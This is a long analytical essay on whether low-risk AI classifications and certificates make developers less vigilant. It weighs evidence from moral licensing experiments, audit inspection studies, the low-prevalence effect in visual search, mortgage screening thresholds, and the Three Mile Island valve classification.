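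Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, found licensing with Monin and Miller's method, but the effect size among more than 3,000 participants was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original study. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later replication of the second hiring experiment, tested 932 Americans online and found almost no effect for ethnicity. For gender, the effect was clearly opposite to licensing, with $d$ between −0.38 and −0.50.

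The studies chosen for single replications could still be unrepresentative. To judge the whole field, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues picked studies at random for *Moral Licensing*. They started with 224 articles and kept about 110 experiments that they could run online. Doctoral students then each repeated one experiment, with 2.5 times as many participants as the original and preregistered methods and analysis. The team dropped one study because its materials had changed meaning over the years. Some experiments contained two findings, so there were 25 findings in total.

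| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

In 80% of the replications, the effect was smaller than in the original study. Even if the original studies had estimated their effects correctly, a typical study had only a 59% chance of detecting the effect it reported.

This audit is hard to dismiss as an attack on a few weak papers because the selection was random. However, it excluded every experiment that needed people to meet in person, which is a serious gap. Donnelly and colleagues presented the audit as slides, and no published paper appears to have followed by early December 2026.

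### When licensing still appears

Ferguson and colleagues examined when good conduct leads to licensing and when it leads to consistency. They combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants, including studies whose authors had not predicted licensing, which earlier meta-analyses had left out. Licensing appeared reliably only in experiments that measured bad things people did, such as cheating (an effect of 0.25), and not in those that measured good things people failed to do, such as giving to charity. Foot-in-the-door studies with charitable requests showed a larger effect in the opposite direction (−0.44).

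This matters for vigilance because less vigilant developers mostly fail to do something. They run fewer tests or leave a complaint unread, which looks more like giving less to charity than like cheating, such as faking a test report. The comparison isn't exact, since a paid tester who skips tests is also breaking an agreement, but it gives some reason to doubt that licensing would reduce ordinary testing. The theories don't explain the pattern well, because people generally find it easier to excuse a failure to do good than to excuse cheating, so licensing should have been easier to find in such failures.

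Being watched may affect moral licensing more than the kind of act does. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The licensing effect was 0.65 when participants knew they were being observed and 0.13 when they were not, or 0.51 and −0.01 after a correction for publication bias. In-person experiments also showed more licensing than online ones.

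Rotella and colleagues argue that licensing is about reputation. Someone who has made a good impression can behave slightly worse without losing it, but this leeway is of no use if nobody is watching. Their result could also explain why the online replications found so little licensing.

But the evidence for the observed condition is limited. It comes from 11 effects and 546 participants, and after the correction the plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The experiments were not designed to test the effect of observation, so those with an audience may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result also conflicts with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which an uninformed audience made no difference, although that experiment was far smaller.

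The table converts the main estimates into the chance that a random licensed person behaves worse than a random control.

| Meta-analysis | Condition | Effect | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | All studies | 0.31 | 59% |
| Kuper and Bott | First correction | −0.05 | 49% |
| Kuper and Bott | Second correction | 0.18 | 55% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Bad acts measured | 0.25 | 57% |
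| Rotella and colleagues | Observed, corrected | 0.51 | 64% |
| Rotella and colleagues | Unobserved, corrected | −0.01 | 50% |

### Licensing in paid work

Most of these experiments took place in settings unlike a software company. List and Momeni (2021) provide a closer comparison in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They received part of their pay in advance, so they could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Some also read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes.

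The employer's donation led more workers to shirk. In the published version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, which covers more than 1,500 workers, the number who shirked rose by 24% when the employer mentioned its good works. The 2017 working paper, which covers more than 3,000 workers, reported a 20% increase. The increase was 30% when the employer said it was donating on the workers' behalf, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, which describes the earlier version. The quality of completed transcriptions did not change significantly.

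In a second experiment, List and Momeni paid for the donation out of workers' wages. Cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity, and by 53% when 29% of it went to charity. The donations also reduced the workers' pay, so resentment could explain some of the increase.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the reverse on the same marketplace. They hired workers to make market research calls to phone numbers they secretly owned, so they could check which calls the workers had actually made. Workers who had read about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer of their five assigned voicemails. Reading about the good works reduced this misreporting about as much as having to sign an honour code, but had no effect on false claims for bonuses.

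Burbano and Chiles point out that List and Momeni's main results were statistically significant only when the message gave the workers themselves credit for the donation, not when the donation was simply the employer's. This suggests a way to reconcile the two experiments, though nobody has tested it directly. People may feel free to behave worse when they feel the credit is theirs, while an employer's good conduct may make them feel obliged to behave well.

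If so, it matters who in an AI company feels responsible for a certificate. The compliance officer who spent months on the application could feel licensed to be less careful, but the engineer who learned about the certificate from an announcement probably wouldn't. The engineer usually has more influence over how much testing the product gets.

### Why certificates fit better than tiers

A risk tier gives developers little reason to feel virtuous. A team whose spam filter falls into the residual class by default has not earned that classification through good conduct, and no official has praised the team for it. If the team tests too little, complacency or effort shifting is a more likely cause than moral licensing.

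One could object that Monin and Miller's students took credit for an act that proved almost nothing, and that a founder might likewise take "minimal risk" as a compliment. Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues (2010), in *Moral Credentialing by Association*, studied whether people also gain moral credentials through their ties to members of racial minorities, particularly close ties they have chosen.

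In all these cases, though, people had made a choice they could point to. The men who read the sexist statements without judging them showed no licensing effect. A developer given a default tier is more like those men, because the developer receives it without choosing anything.

There is also little reason to think that giving a person an official label would make them less careful. Monin and Miller cite research in which calling people helpful made them more helpful, and they leave open when a label makes people feel free to act against it and when it makes them live up to it. "Low-risk" is even less like moral praise, because it describes a product and not the people who made it.

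It is less clear whether moral licensing applies to the Article 6(3) exemption. A team that writes its self-assessment carefully might feel it has been responsible, even though it is mainly following a legal procedure. Pressure to complete the assessment might strengthen this effect. Chicago Booth describes research by Yam, Klotz, He and Reynolds in which employees who helped colleagues because their employer pressured them came to feel entitled, and later reported more misconduct of their own. An engineer whose manager insisted on a long exemption assessment could similarly feel that she had done her share of safety work for the month. However, the research relied partly on employees' own reports and studied favours to colleagues, not legal paperwork.

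Certificates fit moral licensing theory best, because a company applies for one, does some work and receives public credit for meeting a standard. The theory's prediction is still unclear, because demanding good deeds are supposed to encourage people to keep behaving well. A certificate that is easy to get might therefore reduce vigilance more than a demanding one, even if both check the product equally well.

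Certified companies may also have differed from other companies before they were certified. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a Black job applicant, first tried to show that they were not racist. A company that plans to cut its testing would have a similar reason to seek a certificate. A later survey would find that certified companies test less, but this would be a selection effect, not a result of certification. The same problem arises with privacy seals, the badges websites display to show that they protect personal data.

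The comparison is also weak on timing, because in most of these experiments the second decision came minutes after the first, whereas a certificate may be valid for years. Conway and Peetz reported that recent good deeds led to licensing and distant ones to consistency, which would imply that the risk fades as a certificate ages. But when Rotella and Barclay repeated the comparison for recent deeds, people who recalled a good one gave more to charity. It is unclear how long a licensing effect lasts, if there is one.

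### When the certificate is public

Companies usually want people to see their certificates. Licensing seems to be stronger when people are being observed, so publishing a certificate might lead to the most licensing, depending on who can see the testing.

Licensing through reputation works best when the same people see both the good deed and the later conduct. Customers see the badge on the CV company's website but not its test logs. If outsiders can't tell that the company has cut a round of tests, its good reputation with them gives it no extra freedom to do so, because it could have made the cut unnoticed without the badge.

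The company's own managers are a more plausible audience. The manager who celebrated the certificate may also approve the test plan for the next version. If a tester suggests dropping a round of tests, that manager is likely to be sympathetic, having already decided that the team is careful. The effect should be greatest for lapses that others can see and forgive, such as a slow reply to a complaint.

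A regulator could test whether licensing depends on reputation by certifying a group of similar companies and letting only a random half announce the certificate, inside or outside the company. If it does, vigilance should fall more in that half. Complacency should affect both halves about equally, because staff who know of the certificate have the same reason to trust the product. For a fair comparison, people in the same roles would have to know the result at every company.

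Publicity could also make a company more careful. If journalists found that a ranker with a fairness certificate favoured men, the company would look hypocritical as well as careless. Several licensing theorists expect people to avoid obvious lapses in the same area as their good deed, because these would make them look like hypocrites. If they are right, the company would guard against plain bias but might still dismiss an odd complaint about something its certificate doesn't cover, which is often how an unlisted harm would first appear. However, Rotella and colleagues found no more licensing for ambiguous acts than for clear ones, so there is little evidence that a public certificate would make developers neglect unlisted harms in particular.

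## Whether professionals work less carefully on what is marked low-risk

If a default risk tier makes developers careless, complacency and effort shifting are more likely causes than moral licensing. Researchers have studied both in professionals whose job includes finding problems, including auditors, radiologists and mortgage lenders. They usually check less carefully where they expect fewer problems or fewer inspections, which is often a sensible use of their time.

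### Two products and three units of effort

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how a wrong label can do damage even when everyone reasons well. Suppose the CV company has three units of testing effort to divide between its ranker, A, and its format converter, B. Each product may contain one serious harm, and the two harms would be equally bad. If the team spends $h$ units on a product that contains a harm, it finds the harm with probability

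$$1 - e^{-h}$$

One unit finds a harm 63% of the time, two units 86% and three units 95%, so each extra unit raises the detection rate by less than the one before.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that each product contains a harm. The harm the team can expect to miss is

$$M = p_A e^{-h_A} + p_B e^{-h_B}$$

The best split is the one where a little more effort would do equal good on either product. That happens when $p_A e^{-h_A} = p_B e^{-h_B}$, which gives

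$$h_A - h_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Suppose the ranker's risk is 0.20 and the low-risk label leads the team to estimate the converter's at 0.01. The gap should be $\ln 20$, or just under three units, so the ranker gets almost everything and the converter gets 0.002 units. If the converter's true risk is 0.05, it should have had about 0.81 units, enough to find its harm 55% of the time.

| How the team splits its effort | Ranker | Converter | Missed harm if the converter's risk is 0.01 | Missed harm if it is 0.05 |
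|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting the label | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Evenly | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Assuming a risk of 0.05 | 2.19 | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.045 |

The wrong label raises the expected missed harm from about 0.045 to 0.060, or by a third. The team believed an official classification and divided its time correctly given that belief, so the increase doesn't come from bias or laziness. Tiers are still attractive because, as the table shows, a team that trusts a correct label misses less than half as much harm as a team that splits its effort evenly.

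The true risk of 0.05 might also consist of 0.01 from the harms the tiers cover and 0.04 from unlisted harms, such as leaked addresses. The label would then be accurate for the harms it covers but would still mislead the team.

Even modest doubt about the label should change the split. If the team thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the converter's risk is 0.05 and a three-in-four chance that it is 0.01, its average estimate is 0.02. The converter should then get 0.35 units, enough to find its harm 29% of the time. A team that gives the converter nothing is treating the label as close to certain.

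Adding testers also reduces the harm a wrong label causes. With five units instead of three, a team that trusts the label would still give the converter about one unit, and the extra missed harm due to the label would fall from 0.015 to 0.006.

### Auditors and the accounts they trust

Auditors check whether a company's accounts contain serious errors or fraud, which they call misstatements. Under risk-based auditing, they spend more effort on the accounts most likely to be wrong. Auditors usually assign the risk ratings themselves, much as a provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption.

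Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, studied risk-based auditing with a laboratory game. Participants played either auditors, who divided their resources among several accounts, or managers, who could misstate those accounts. The auditors concentrated on accounts with a high risk of ordinary error and neglected those that seemed safe. The managers took advantage of this by misstating the seemingly safe accounts more often than the risky ones, so the auditors' trust in the low-risk rating helped make it wrong.

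Bowlin asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected of them and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, adds that they used more resources overall and that almost all of the increase went to those accounts.

The unprompted auditors therefore seem to have had resources to spare, and they neglected the low-risk accounts because they hadn't thought of a reason to look there. This is closer to complacency than to effort shifting. The question's effect also held whether the auditors had more or fewer resources, whereas effort shifting should fade as resources grow.

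The comparison with AI is closest when someone is looking for a weak spot. A thief who wants job applicants' personal data has good reason to attack the converter if the company tests it less than the ranker. Nobody directs accidental faults, such as misread dates, at the product with the fewest tests. For these faults, Bowlin's experiment suggests only that people who know where the ordinary risk is may not ask what else could go wrong.

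Auditors can also trust a rating for too long. Many start the year's work from documents filled in with the previous year's content. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* (Bonner and Majors, 2025) reports an experiment with audit staff that replicated earlier findings that such documents make auditors' risk assessments less accurate. Regulators had worried that auditors were missing changes in their clients' risks. A provider that copies its exemption assessment from one version of a product to the next could also miss changes in risk, particularly if customers have started using the product differently.

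### Auditors who expect an inspector

Regulators who inspect auditors also concentrate on high risks. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) mostly selects audits of companies whose accounts are more likely to contain serious misstatements. Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* estimates that it inspected about 9% of the audits of US public companies in 2018. A bad inspection result can damage an auditor's pay, promotion prospects and reputation. In a survey by Houston and Stefaniak, most audit partners said they tried to predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose. Some partners at one of the Big Four accounting firms obtained confidential information about planned inspections, which led to criminal prosecutions.

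Studies of company records generally link inspections with better audits on average, but the audits that inspectors are unlikely to choose could still get worse. Franzel, a PCAOB board member, said in 2013 that partners' guesses about inspections made her question "what's happening on the audits that partners think are not being inspected".

Bhaskar tested this in an experiment accepted for publication in 2019. She recruited 105 undergraduates and analysed the results of the 96 who had understood the penalty for a wrong report. In each of 20 rounds, a student checked two assets that a seller claimed had a high value. The lower-risk asset had a 20% chance of having a low value, and the higher-risk asset had a 40% chance. Students could spend up to six units of effort, with at least one on each asset. More effort made a warning more likely if the value was low. They then reported each asset's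 value as high or low.

About half of the students also faced inspections. In each round, a review board had a 50% chance of examining their work on one asset, which would be the higher-risk one 95% of the time. The board fined students who had made too little effort, and the experimenter announced the fines to the group at the end. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that, with or without inspections, students would earn the most by spending three units on each asset and following the warnings. It would therefore be hard to explain any effect of the inspections as a rational response to money.

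| Average result | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on the higher-risk asset | 2.57 | 3.38 |
| Effort on the lower-risk asset | 2.41 | 2.27 |
| Warnings ignored, higher-risk asset | 10.3% | 6.0% |
| Warnings ignored, lower-risk asset | 8.8% | 14.2% |

Inspections clearly increased effort on the higher-risk asset. Effort on the lower-risk asset fell slightly, but that could easily be chance. The students' total effort rose from about 5.0 units to 5.6, so they did not simply move effort from one asset to the other.

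Students handled warnings about the lower-risk asset worse when there were inspections. A warning had a 90% chance of being right, and ignoring it cost 2,700 units of experimental money on average, compared with 500 for heeding it. After adjusting for the round and the semester, Bhaskar found that students ignored 15.1% of these warnings with inspections and 7.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). In a smaller preliminary study with 44 participants, the gap was larger, at 19.3% against 2.4%.

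A company that behaved like these students would run its usual tests on the converter and then dismiss a result that looked wrong. A regulator that counted only testing hours would miss the problem.

Bhaskar attributes the bad decisions to anxiety about inspection, which she says narrows people's attention to the item the inspector is likely to examine and makes them careless with everything else. If she is right, the pressure on high-risk products could make developers careless about low-risk ones even if nobody believed the low-risk label. The evidence for her explanation is mixed. Students who felt more pressure about the higher-risk asset reported more anxiety, and more anxious students ignored more warnings. But average anxiety did not differ significantly between students with inspections and those without.

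The effect also seems to depend on resources being scarce. In a supplementary study, Bhaskar let participants spend up to seven units. Inspections no longer increased effort more for the higher-risk asset, and they no longer led to worse decisions on the lower-risk one. In a pilot study without a limit or inspections, people chose to spend 7.11 units on average, so a limit of seven hardly restricted them. But with only 42 participants, the supplementary study could have missed a modest effect.

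Practising auditors have more training and more to lose than students. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright (2024) gave 182 experienced auditors a planning task and varied whether inspectors were likely to look at one of the accounts. When inspection was likely, the auditors planned more hours for that account and fewer for the others, even if the others had a high risk of misstatement. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the same title, they planned about seven more hours for trade receivables (money customers owe the company), although the risk of misstatement in that account had not changed.

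This is the clearest evidence of effort shifting among professionals, because the auditors gave more hours to one account and fewer to others. It also separates the risk of harm from the risk of inspection, which usually go together under a tiered law. The auditors responded to the risk of inspection even when it was a poor guide to the risk of harm. But they were planning a hypothetical audit, and might have adjusted their hours if they had found problems during real work.

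A small change to the effort model captures this behaviour. Suppose the CV company knows that the true risks are 0.20 and 0.05, but a missed harm in the ranker would cost it four times as much because an inspector would probably find it. The best split for the company is now

$$h_A - h_B = \ln\frac{4 \times 0.20}{0.05} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77$$

The company gives the converter 0.11 units instead of 0.81, and the expected missed harm rises from 0.045 to 0.056. Correcting the label would not help, because the company already knows the risks. It neglects the converter because it expects to pay less for missing a harm there.

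### Searching for what is rarely there

Auditors in these experiments decided where to spend effort. People can also become worse at noticing a problem they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

Wolfe and colleagues first studied the low prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect with simple shapes, driving hazards, and images of skin and breast cancer.

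Some of this effect may come from the way laboratories run these experiments, since people who press the "absent" button hundreds of times can get into the habit of pressing it too soon (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*). But experts in real clinics show the effect as well. Breast cancer screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of them had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

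The cases were identical, so harder images can't explain the difference. Other features of the settings might, since one was a special session and the other an ordinary working day. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that training and high stakes protect people from the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and lists airport security staff among those who show it.

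People may miss rare targets because their minds wander rather than because they are complacent. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in half of the searches for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. As expected, people missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and mind wandering accounted for most of this effect in most of the analyses.

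If Dewis and colleagues are right, searchers miss targets mainly because long stretches without one bore them, and less because they believe a target is unlikely. A tester who has read months of clean logs from the converter would then miss a fault whatever the converter's legal tier. The low-risk label would contribute only if it made the tester expect even fewer faults, or led the company to give the job to someone with less reason to concentrate.

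The low-prevalence effect is limited evidence about a low-risk label, because the experiments changed how often targets appeared and not what people had heard about a product, as a legal tier does. A converter with few faults is boring to test with or without a label, so the effect lowers both $V_0$, the developer's vigilance without a label, and $V_L$, its vigilance with one.

Incentives may help, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied both how common targets were and how much people earned for finding them. When the two conflicted, frequency affected the search more than reward did. People were better at finding rare targets when the rewards were unequal than when all targets paid the same. Testers may therefore still notice fewer faults in the converter, even if their company tells them those faults matter just as much.

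Visual search also offers a rough analogy for unlisted harms. Radiologists sometimes have to notice an unexpected problem while looking for a particular disease. *How did I miss that?* imitates this by asking people to look for specific targets and a broad category of targets at the same time. When category targets made up a fifth of all targets, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. When both kinds were equally common, the error rates were 23% and 9%. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones.

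A tester who is given a list of known harms and told to look for "anything else" has a similar task. The experiment suggests that the tester would often miss unlisted harms, especially rare ones. But the tester would have this problem in the high-risk tier too, where a longer list of required checks might make it worse. Everyone in the experiment also knew what belonged to the category, while a team may not recognise an unlisted harm.

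### Mortgage lenders and the 620 credit score

American mortgage lending around the 2008 financial crisis provides a test in which real money was at stake. Lenders rated borrowers by their FICO score, a summary of a person's credit history. Most scores lie between 500 and 800, with higher scores meaning a lower risk of default. Many lenders treated 620 as an important boundary, although borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost the same. If lenders checked borrowers above the boundary less carefully, loans just above it should have defaulted more often than loans just below it.

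This comparison avoids much of the selection problem that a study of Article 6(3) exemptions would have, because borrowers cannot easily push their credit scores just past a chosen number.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, found the expected pattern. A December 2008 version of the paper examined more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006, concentrating on low-documentation loans. Lenders asked for little proof of income or assets on these loans, so their own checks mattered more. Loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 did worse than loans to those just below, though the borrowers should have been slightly safer. These loans defaulted within two years at a rate 10–25% higher than the average default rate of 5%, a difference of roughly half to one percentage point.

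Loans with full documentation had a similar boundary at a credit score of 600, but Keys and colleagues found no significant difference in defaults there. Lenders already had most of the relevant facts about these borrowers on paper, so skipping further checks made little difference.

Keys and colleagues blame securitization, in which lenders sell their loans and investors buy shares in large bundles of them. They argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores of at least 620. In their account, lenders had less reason to check these borrowers because investors were more likely to bear the loss from a default.

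Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer a rival explanation that is much closer to a risk tier. In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of the two government-sponsored companies that bought large numbers of American mortgages, sent lenders a letter with instructions for three groups of borrowers:

- Above 660, the lender should do a "basic" review.
- From 620 to 660, it should do a "comprehensive" review of the borrower's credit history.
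- Below 620, it should be "cautious" and do a particularly detailed review.

Fannie Mae, the other company, set similar boundaries, and both built them into the software that most lenders used. Lenders that sold loans to either company were contractually required to follow its guidelines. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders checked less above 620 because a powerful buyer had told them that less checking was enough.

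Their data included the loans that lenders kept as well as those they sold. In their main sample, from 2003 to 2007, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of 23.2%, and by 2.1 points at 660, from a base of 15.3%. The share of loans that lenders sold hardly changed at either score, so lenders probably weren't checking less carefully because the loans were easier to sell. The share of low-documentation loans also jumped at both scores, which is fairly direct evidence that lenders were asking for less documentation.

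The two sides also interpret the data differently. Keys and colleagues object that Bubb and Kaufman mixed two markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. They also point to Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against predatory lending briefly made some loans harder to sell. The difference between loans above and below 620 shrank while the states strictly enforced these laws, and returned soon after their repeal.

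Bubb and Kaufman reply that 18% of the loans in their main sample belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They add that the state laws restricted risky lending directly and did not change the share of loans that lenders sold. The boundaries also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market shut down. Keys, Seru and Vig used data on both sold and bank-held loans in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012) and still concluded that securitization affected checks on low-documentation loans to riskier borrowers.

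Freddie Mac's letter and the steady share of loans sold make Bubb and Kaufman's account more convincing for the market as a whole, though securitization may have added to the effect in the riskiest part of the market. Both sides agree that lenders screened borrowers less carefully just above a credit score of 620.

It doesn't follow that the lenders were complacent. Bubb and Kaufman show that a rational lender could produce the same jump, because many checks are all-or-nothing. A lender either interviews an applicant or doesn't. Let $x$ be the chance that the borrower will repay, $c$ the cost of a check for each dollar lent, and $s$ the chance that the check exposes somebody who would default. The check is worth its cost only if $(1-x)s > c$, so the lender stops checking at

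$$\bar{x} = 1 - \frac{c}{s}$$

Suppose a check costs 2 cents per dollar lent and exposes half of the borrowers who would default. The lender then stops checking once the chance of repayment reaches 96%. Just below that point, the check catches half of the defaulters, so about 2% of the loans go bad. Just above it, the lender doesn't check and 4% go bad, so the safer borrowers default twice as often even though the lender has made no mistake.

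Risk tiers could have the same effect in AI. If the high-risk duties are effective, a CV tool just below the high-risk threshold could cause more harm than a slightly riskier tool that has to meet them. That alone would not show that the first tool's developer had become complacent, or that lawmakers had put the threshold in the wrong place.

Lenders also charged about 0.06 percentage points more interest just above 620. They seem to have known, at least in part, that these loans were riskier, which is hard to reconcile with pure complacency. The increase was small compared with the jump in defaults, and Bubb and Kaufman suggest that the housing bubble led lenders to underestimate what lighter checks would cost.

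The lenders' reasoning would be harder to defend in an AI company. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, the lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to weigh the full loss against the cost of checking. But if the converter garbles an applicant's CV, most of the loss falls on the applicant, so a developer that checks only when checking saves it money would check too little, with or without a label. The mortgage data also concern one well-known harm that lenders could measure, so they provide no evidence about unlisted harms.

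### How an AI developer's position differs from an auditor's

Of these professions, auditing is the closest to AI development under a tiered law, because auditors also work with risk ratings, limited time and the prospect of inspection. But some differences between the two suggest that a low-risk label would affect developers more than a low risk rating affects auditors, and others suggest it would affect them less.

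An auditor has to do some work on every client, and Bhaskar's students had to spend at least one unit on each asset. The AI Act sets no such minimum for testing products in the residual class, so a developer's effort could fall much further than an auditor's. In the effort model, the last unit matters most. Cutting effort from one unit to none lowers the chance of finding a harm from 63% to zero, while cutting it from three units to two lowers the chance by only about nine percentage points.

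Developers and auditors also have different reasons to avoid bad news. Auditors risk annoying a client, which Bhaskar represented with a charge of 500 for disagreeing with the seller. A developer that tests its exempt converter might discover that the tool materially influences hiring decisions, and could then lose the exemption and face the full high-risk duties. The developer therefore has a reason not to test its product, and an auditor with a low-risk client doesn't have that reason in the same form.

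Inspections have probably influenced AI developers less than auditors so far. In the survey by Houston and Stefaniak, all 107 partners from large audit firms had been through at least one PCAOB inspection, and the PCAOB can fine individuals and bar them from auditing public companies. The AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun, so no developer has yet been inspected under them. Companies may already be moving staff to their high-risk products in preparation, but the fear that Bhaskar describes would take time to develop.

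Many AI companies also have fewer places to shift effort than audit partners do. An audit partner must serve several clients in the same busy season, whereas a start-up may sell only one product, although it can still move people from testing to sales. Shifting effort between products is therefore mainly a risk in larger companies, but complacency could occur in a company of any size.

Finally, an auditor who misses a misstatement may never hear about it, but users of a faulty AI product sometimes complain to its developers. A run of complaints can correct a false sense of safety. This works best when the person harmed can see the fault. A recruiter would notice if the converter crashed, but an applicant whose foreign diploma it misread would probably get no interview and never learn why.

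## Product safety: classifications, certificates and what followed

Nuclear and aviation regulators also classify equipment by how much harm its failure could do, and how closely engineers check it depends on its class. In two well-documented accidents, equipment in a lenient class played a central part. Investigators read internal documents and questioned the people involved, so they could trace who had classified the equipment, why, and how people treated it after that.

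### The valve that was not "safety-related"

Early on 28 March 1979, mechanical faults disrupted the cooling of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed. For more than two hours the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant, and they cut back the emergency cooling that would have kept the accident small.

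President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. According to its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrated its design reviews on items labelled "safety-related". Items without that label needed no licensing review or backup, and did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria or even be testable. NRC inspectors ordinarily did not look at them.

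The NRC had no precise criteria for the label. The utility made the first decision and the NRC approved it. A provider using the Article 6(3) exemption has even more freedom, because it needs no approval.

The relief valve was not classified as "safety-related" because a second valve behind it, the block valve, could shut the pipe if the relief valve stuck. The block valve was not classified as "safety-related" either, because it had the relief valve in front of it. Each argument is reasonable if somebody checks the other valve, but because both were accepted, neither valve got the required checks.

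The utility, Metropolitan Edison, had a quality assurance programme that met the NRC's requirements, but those requirements covered only "safety-related" systems. The Kemeny Commission found that the relief valve had received no quality assurance review, and that the programme did not cover its maintenance or the procedures for using it. The same was true of the condensate polishers, which purify water returning to the steam generators. The polishers had caused problems for 18 months and probably started the accident. The company also had no requirement to report, resolve or look for trends in problems with equipment outside the "safety-related" class.

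Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. One of those failures seems to have been at Three Mile Island itself, where the valve stuck open a year before the accident. The utility responded by installing the misleading light. For weeks before the accident, the pipe beyond the valve had been well above 130°F, the temperature at which the utility's own procedure called for closing the block valve, but nobody had closed it.

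It is harder to say whether the classification made anyone less vigilant. In the notation used earlier, the gap between $V_H$ and $V_L$ was clearly large, because the rules required checks on one class of equipment and not on the other. The Kemeny Commission also concluded that the NRC's "artificial categories" had led companies to do no more than follow the rules, and to assume that a plant that followed them was safe. This conclusion concerns $V_0 - V_L$, the vigilance lost because of the label itself. The Commission was more cautious about the wider effect, writing that the emphasis on labelled items "appears to interfere" with a broader concern for safety.

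Much of its evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the utility was careless about everything. The utility had too few inspectors to carry out its own quality assurance plan, and it handled problems with "safety-related" equipment poorly too. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. In the plant's other unit, boron stalactites more than a foot long hung from the valves. A company like this might have neglected the relief valve even if nobody had classified it.

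### "Generic" problems and lesser accidents

The NRC used another label, "generic", for safety problems that affected several plants. The label did not mean that a problem was minor, but once the NRC's staff had applied it, they could license an individual plant without solving the problem. Some of these problems stayed open for years.

In 1976, during the licensing review of the Three Mile Island reactor, an advisory committee recommended more study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones. The staff designated this a generic issue. The reactor got its licence two years later with the issue unresolved.

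This is closer to effort shifting than to complacency. The staff had licences to issue, and the label let them leave a difficult question unresolved. The label also affected the regulator's vigilance, not the company's. Tiered AI laws could similarly affect the authorities that enforce them if officials who see a worrying pattern across many exempt products have no individual case in which to deal with it.

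The engineers also focused too narrowly on the accidents they considered serious. According to the overview of the Kemeny Commission's report, *The Need For Change* (1979), regulators and companies began by asking which equipment failure would be worst, and they studied the sudden break of a huge cooling pipe in great detail. Many came to believe that if a plant could survive that, they didn't need to worry about "less important" accidents.

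A huge pipe break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, whereas a small leak develops slowly and the response may depend on people making the right decisions. Operators at Three Mile Island faced a combination of small failures that their training had not prepared them for. The Kemeny Commission pointed out that such combinations are likely to occur much more often than huge accidents. The NRC did not require applicants to analyse what would happen if two components failed independently.

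The industry also used an accident category to argue against a safeguard. From 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. An industry group objected, partly because it thought the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, which were more severe than any that plants had to be designed for. The requirement was delayed, and during the accident the control room could not display the full range of temperatures in the reactor core.

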